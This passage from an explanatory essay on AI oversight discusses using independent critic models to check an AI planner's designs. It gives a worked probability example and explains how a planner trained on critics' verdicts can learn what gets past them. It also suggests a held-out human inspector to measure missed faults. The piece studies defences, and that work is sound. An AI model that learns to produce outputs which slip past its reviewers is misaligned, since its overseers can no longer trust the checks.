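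The critics are useful only if they make different mistakes from the reviewers. In the transport example, 45 bad designs looked good to people. If a critic rejects 90% of those and none of the 10 good ones, 4.5 bad designs remain on average, and the chance that an accepted design is good rises from 18% to 69% (10/14.5). If the critic was trained on the same human judgements and accepts the same 45 designs, the chance stays at 18%. Using models from several companies may not help much if they were all trained on similar text.

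Critics can also lose their independence over time. If developers train the planner on the critics' verdicts, it can learn what gets past them, and Kumar and Garrabrant's argument then applies to the critics as well. There is also commercial pressure to use a single system instead, because running several planners and critics costs more and takes longer. The temptation to do so will grow as AI becomes more reliable.

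Drexler acknowledges that dangerous AI agents could still emerge elsewhere, and that preventing this may require human cooperation that is hard to achieve. Within one organisation, keeping some reviewers' verdicts out of training can partly reduce the risk. For example, an electrician could inspect a random sample of approved cabinet plans, and the organisation could use the results only to estimate how many bad plans the other checks miss. If developers change the planner whenever the electrician finds a fault, they will gradually select for plans that get past the electrician too, so they would need a new inspector from time to time.
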